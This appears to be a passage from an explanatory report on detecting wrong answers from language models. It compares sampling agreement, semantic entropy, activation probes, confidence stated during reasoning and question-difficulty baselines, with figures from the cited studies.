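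Fewer repeats would help, but only up to a point. When Pishehvar and colleagues tested agreement on GSM8K with a small Gemma model, the AUROC was about the same with ten answers (0.862) as with five (0.865), but fell to 0.791 with three.

### Why a consistent error still passes

Agreement between runs can't catch a mistake that the model keeps repeating. If each run independently gives a particular answer with probability $p$, all five runs give it with probability $p^5$, whether the answer is right or wrong. This is 3% for $p = 0.5$ and 77% for $p = 0.95$. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that techniques for detecting false answers detect consistency, not correctness.

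Repeated errors seem to be common in models trained to follow instructions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined wrong factual answers that such models had given a token-based score of at least 0.95. When they sampled ten more answers to each question, 68.4% of these errors recurred consistently. Voting among ten answers removed only 6.8% of one model's high-confidence errors, while the audit's check removed 92% of all wrong answers.

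Two differences probably explain most of this contrast. Huang and colleagues selected the errors with the highest token probabilities, which are the ones most likely to repeat. They also required the check to keep at least 97% of right answers, whereas the audit's check kept only about 55%. A developer who can accept losing only a few right answers should expect a result closer to 6.8%.

Huang and colleagues attribute high-confidence errors to instruction tuning, because instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of them as the base models did. They attribute most of the increase to changed weights, but their figures suggest that the chat format matters a great deal. When they removed it, high-confidence errors fell from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B and from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. Both counts were still well above the base models', so the training also had an effect.

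Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. As model size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors would therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors.

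The paper also tested semantic entropy, a measure that groups answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Five matching answers have an entropy of 0, and a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.67. On self-consistent errors, this measure had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. A low score was almost guaranteed, because errors chosen for their perfect agreement have an entropy near zero and can't look less certain than right answers.

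A different model is more likely to catch these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. The video-labelling team from the first section had less success with extra models, so a developer would need to measure how often the models' errors overlap on their own task.

### Probes and their three thresholds

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. It reads the list of numbers $\mathbf{a}$ that the model computes at one of its layers, and a simple version turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

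$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b)}}$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The model doesn't have to report anything, and one run is enough.

The probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors, far better than semantic entropy. They did worse on a question set they hadn't been trained on. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised the range to between 0.79 and 0.93. In one test, a probe on a larger second model scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 with the original model's probe, so the second model provided nearly all the useful information.

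In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) got much higher scores on a narrower task. They gave four small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. They also ran one model again with extended reasoning on. Probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, while the best signal based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. When asked to state their confidence, the models almost always chose one of the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

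To turn a probe's score into an alarm, Goel and colleagues set three thresholds:

| Threshold | How they set it | What it trades away |
|---|---|---|
| Youden | the score that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate | ignores how rare errors are and what each mistake costs |
| Conservative | the score that 99% of error-free examples fall below | keeps false alarms near 1%, however many errors it misses |
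| Loose | 0.7 times the Youden threshold | catches more errors, with no limit on false alarms |

The Youden threshold gives the lowest expected loss only when a miss is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as a false alarm, where $\pi$ is the share of cases that contain an error. A miss must therefore be exactly as bad as a false alarm if half of all cases contain an error, and 99 times as bad if 1% do.

For one Qwen model, the "conservative" threshold (0.584) was lower than the Youden threshold (0.595), so it would raise slightly more alarms despite its name. The probe separated the two groups so well that the Youden threshold was already above the scores of 99% of the error-free examples. The loose threshold would be about 0.42.

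The probes' main weakness is that they detected planted errors but didn't predict wrong final answers, and a better threshold wouldn't fix that. Among problems with a planted error, their AUROC for predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53. However, the test could easily have missed a moderately useful signal. It seems to have covered only 86 problems per model, and a failure counted only if the model had solved the error-free version, which happened at most about 27 times.

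Acting on the alarm also had mixed results. Regenerating the suspect step corrected 21 of one model's wrong answers but made 16 right answers wrong. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four answers and made one wrong.

An app developer can't use a probe on the Apple model, because the interface doesn't expose the model's internal activity. Apple would have to run the probe and report the score.

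### Confidence while the model is still reasoning

Asking a model for its confidence during the work, rather than only at the final answer, might let it go back as soon as it made a mistake. Theron (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. After every step of a mathematics problem, each model stated its confidence in that step and in all the work so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first error in each of 2,017 faulty solutions.

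At the first error, average confidence in the work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561.

The models did respond to doubt that somebody else supplied. Theron replaced the stated confidence at the first error with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. He did the same at sound steps:

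| Model | Recovered from an error, 95% → 10% | Stayed right after a sound step, 95% → 10% | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The last column is the share of alarms that must be correct for the intervention to do more good than harm. If doubt raises recovery by $\Delta_e$ at an error and lowers success by $\Delta_s$ at a sound step, that share is

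$$\frac{\Delta_s}{\Delta_e + \Delta_s}$$

For Llama, this is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. Alarms based on drops in its own confidence wouldn't meet that standard. A drop of at least 10 points occurred at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of comparable sound steps, so if one step in six contains the first error, only about 30% of such alarms would be correct.

Theron didn't test models trained for long reasoning, so the result may not apply to them. Del and colleagues found that the confidence such models stated at the end of a mathematics problem was moderately useful. Asking about a finished step in a new conversation might also help, as it sometimes did with deceptive answers.

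### What the question alone reveals

Theron also tried a monitor that used only the step number, rating later steps as more likely to be wrong. Its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.74, compared with at most 0.60 for the model's stated confidence. The monitor scored this well because every step after the first error counted as off track. A signal can therefore look useful when it only reflects readily available information, such as the step number.

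Pishehvar and colleagues nearly made this mistake with semantic entropy. They wanted to know when a small model's answer was wrong, so that a larger model could take over. On invented arithmetic problems, the measure did well, until they compared it with a simple rule that counted the digits and operations in the question:

| Questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Difficulty, AUROC | How they measured difficulty |
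|---|---|---|---|
| Invented arithmetic, first run | 0.830 | 0.839 | digits and operations in the question |
| Invented arithmetic, second run | 0.867 | 0.830 | the same |
| GSM8K | 0.871 | 0.649 | calculation lines in the reference solution |

Repeating the arithmetic test changed the entropy result by about 0.04, so the differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Ten answers from the small model gave no information beyond what the question itself provided. On GSM8K, agreement clearly beat the difficulty measure, even though that measure used the solution, which a real system wouldn't have.

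Counting calculation lines is a crude way to measure difficulty, so the GSM8K comparison doesn't show how much the question text could reveal. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried looking up how the small model had done on similar questions, which gave an AUROC of only 0.607. A classifier trained on more questions might do better, so agreement's true advantage could be smaller than 0.22.

The audit of the Apple model didn't include a baseline of this kind. For factual questions, an obvious one is the subject's popularity, since Huang and colleagues found that high-confidence errors were concentrated on less popular subjects. If popularity predicted errors nearly as well as agreement did, an app could look it up and run the model once instead of five times.

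A signal that detects the small model's errors may be worse at predicting whether a larger model would correct them. On GSM8K, both of Pishehvar and colleagues' models were wrong on 42.8% of questions. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but its AUROC for predicting which ones the large model would fix was 0.734. In a small trial on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure people and things, both models were wrong 72% of the time. An app that forwarded those questions to the larger model would usually get a second wrong answer.
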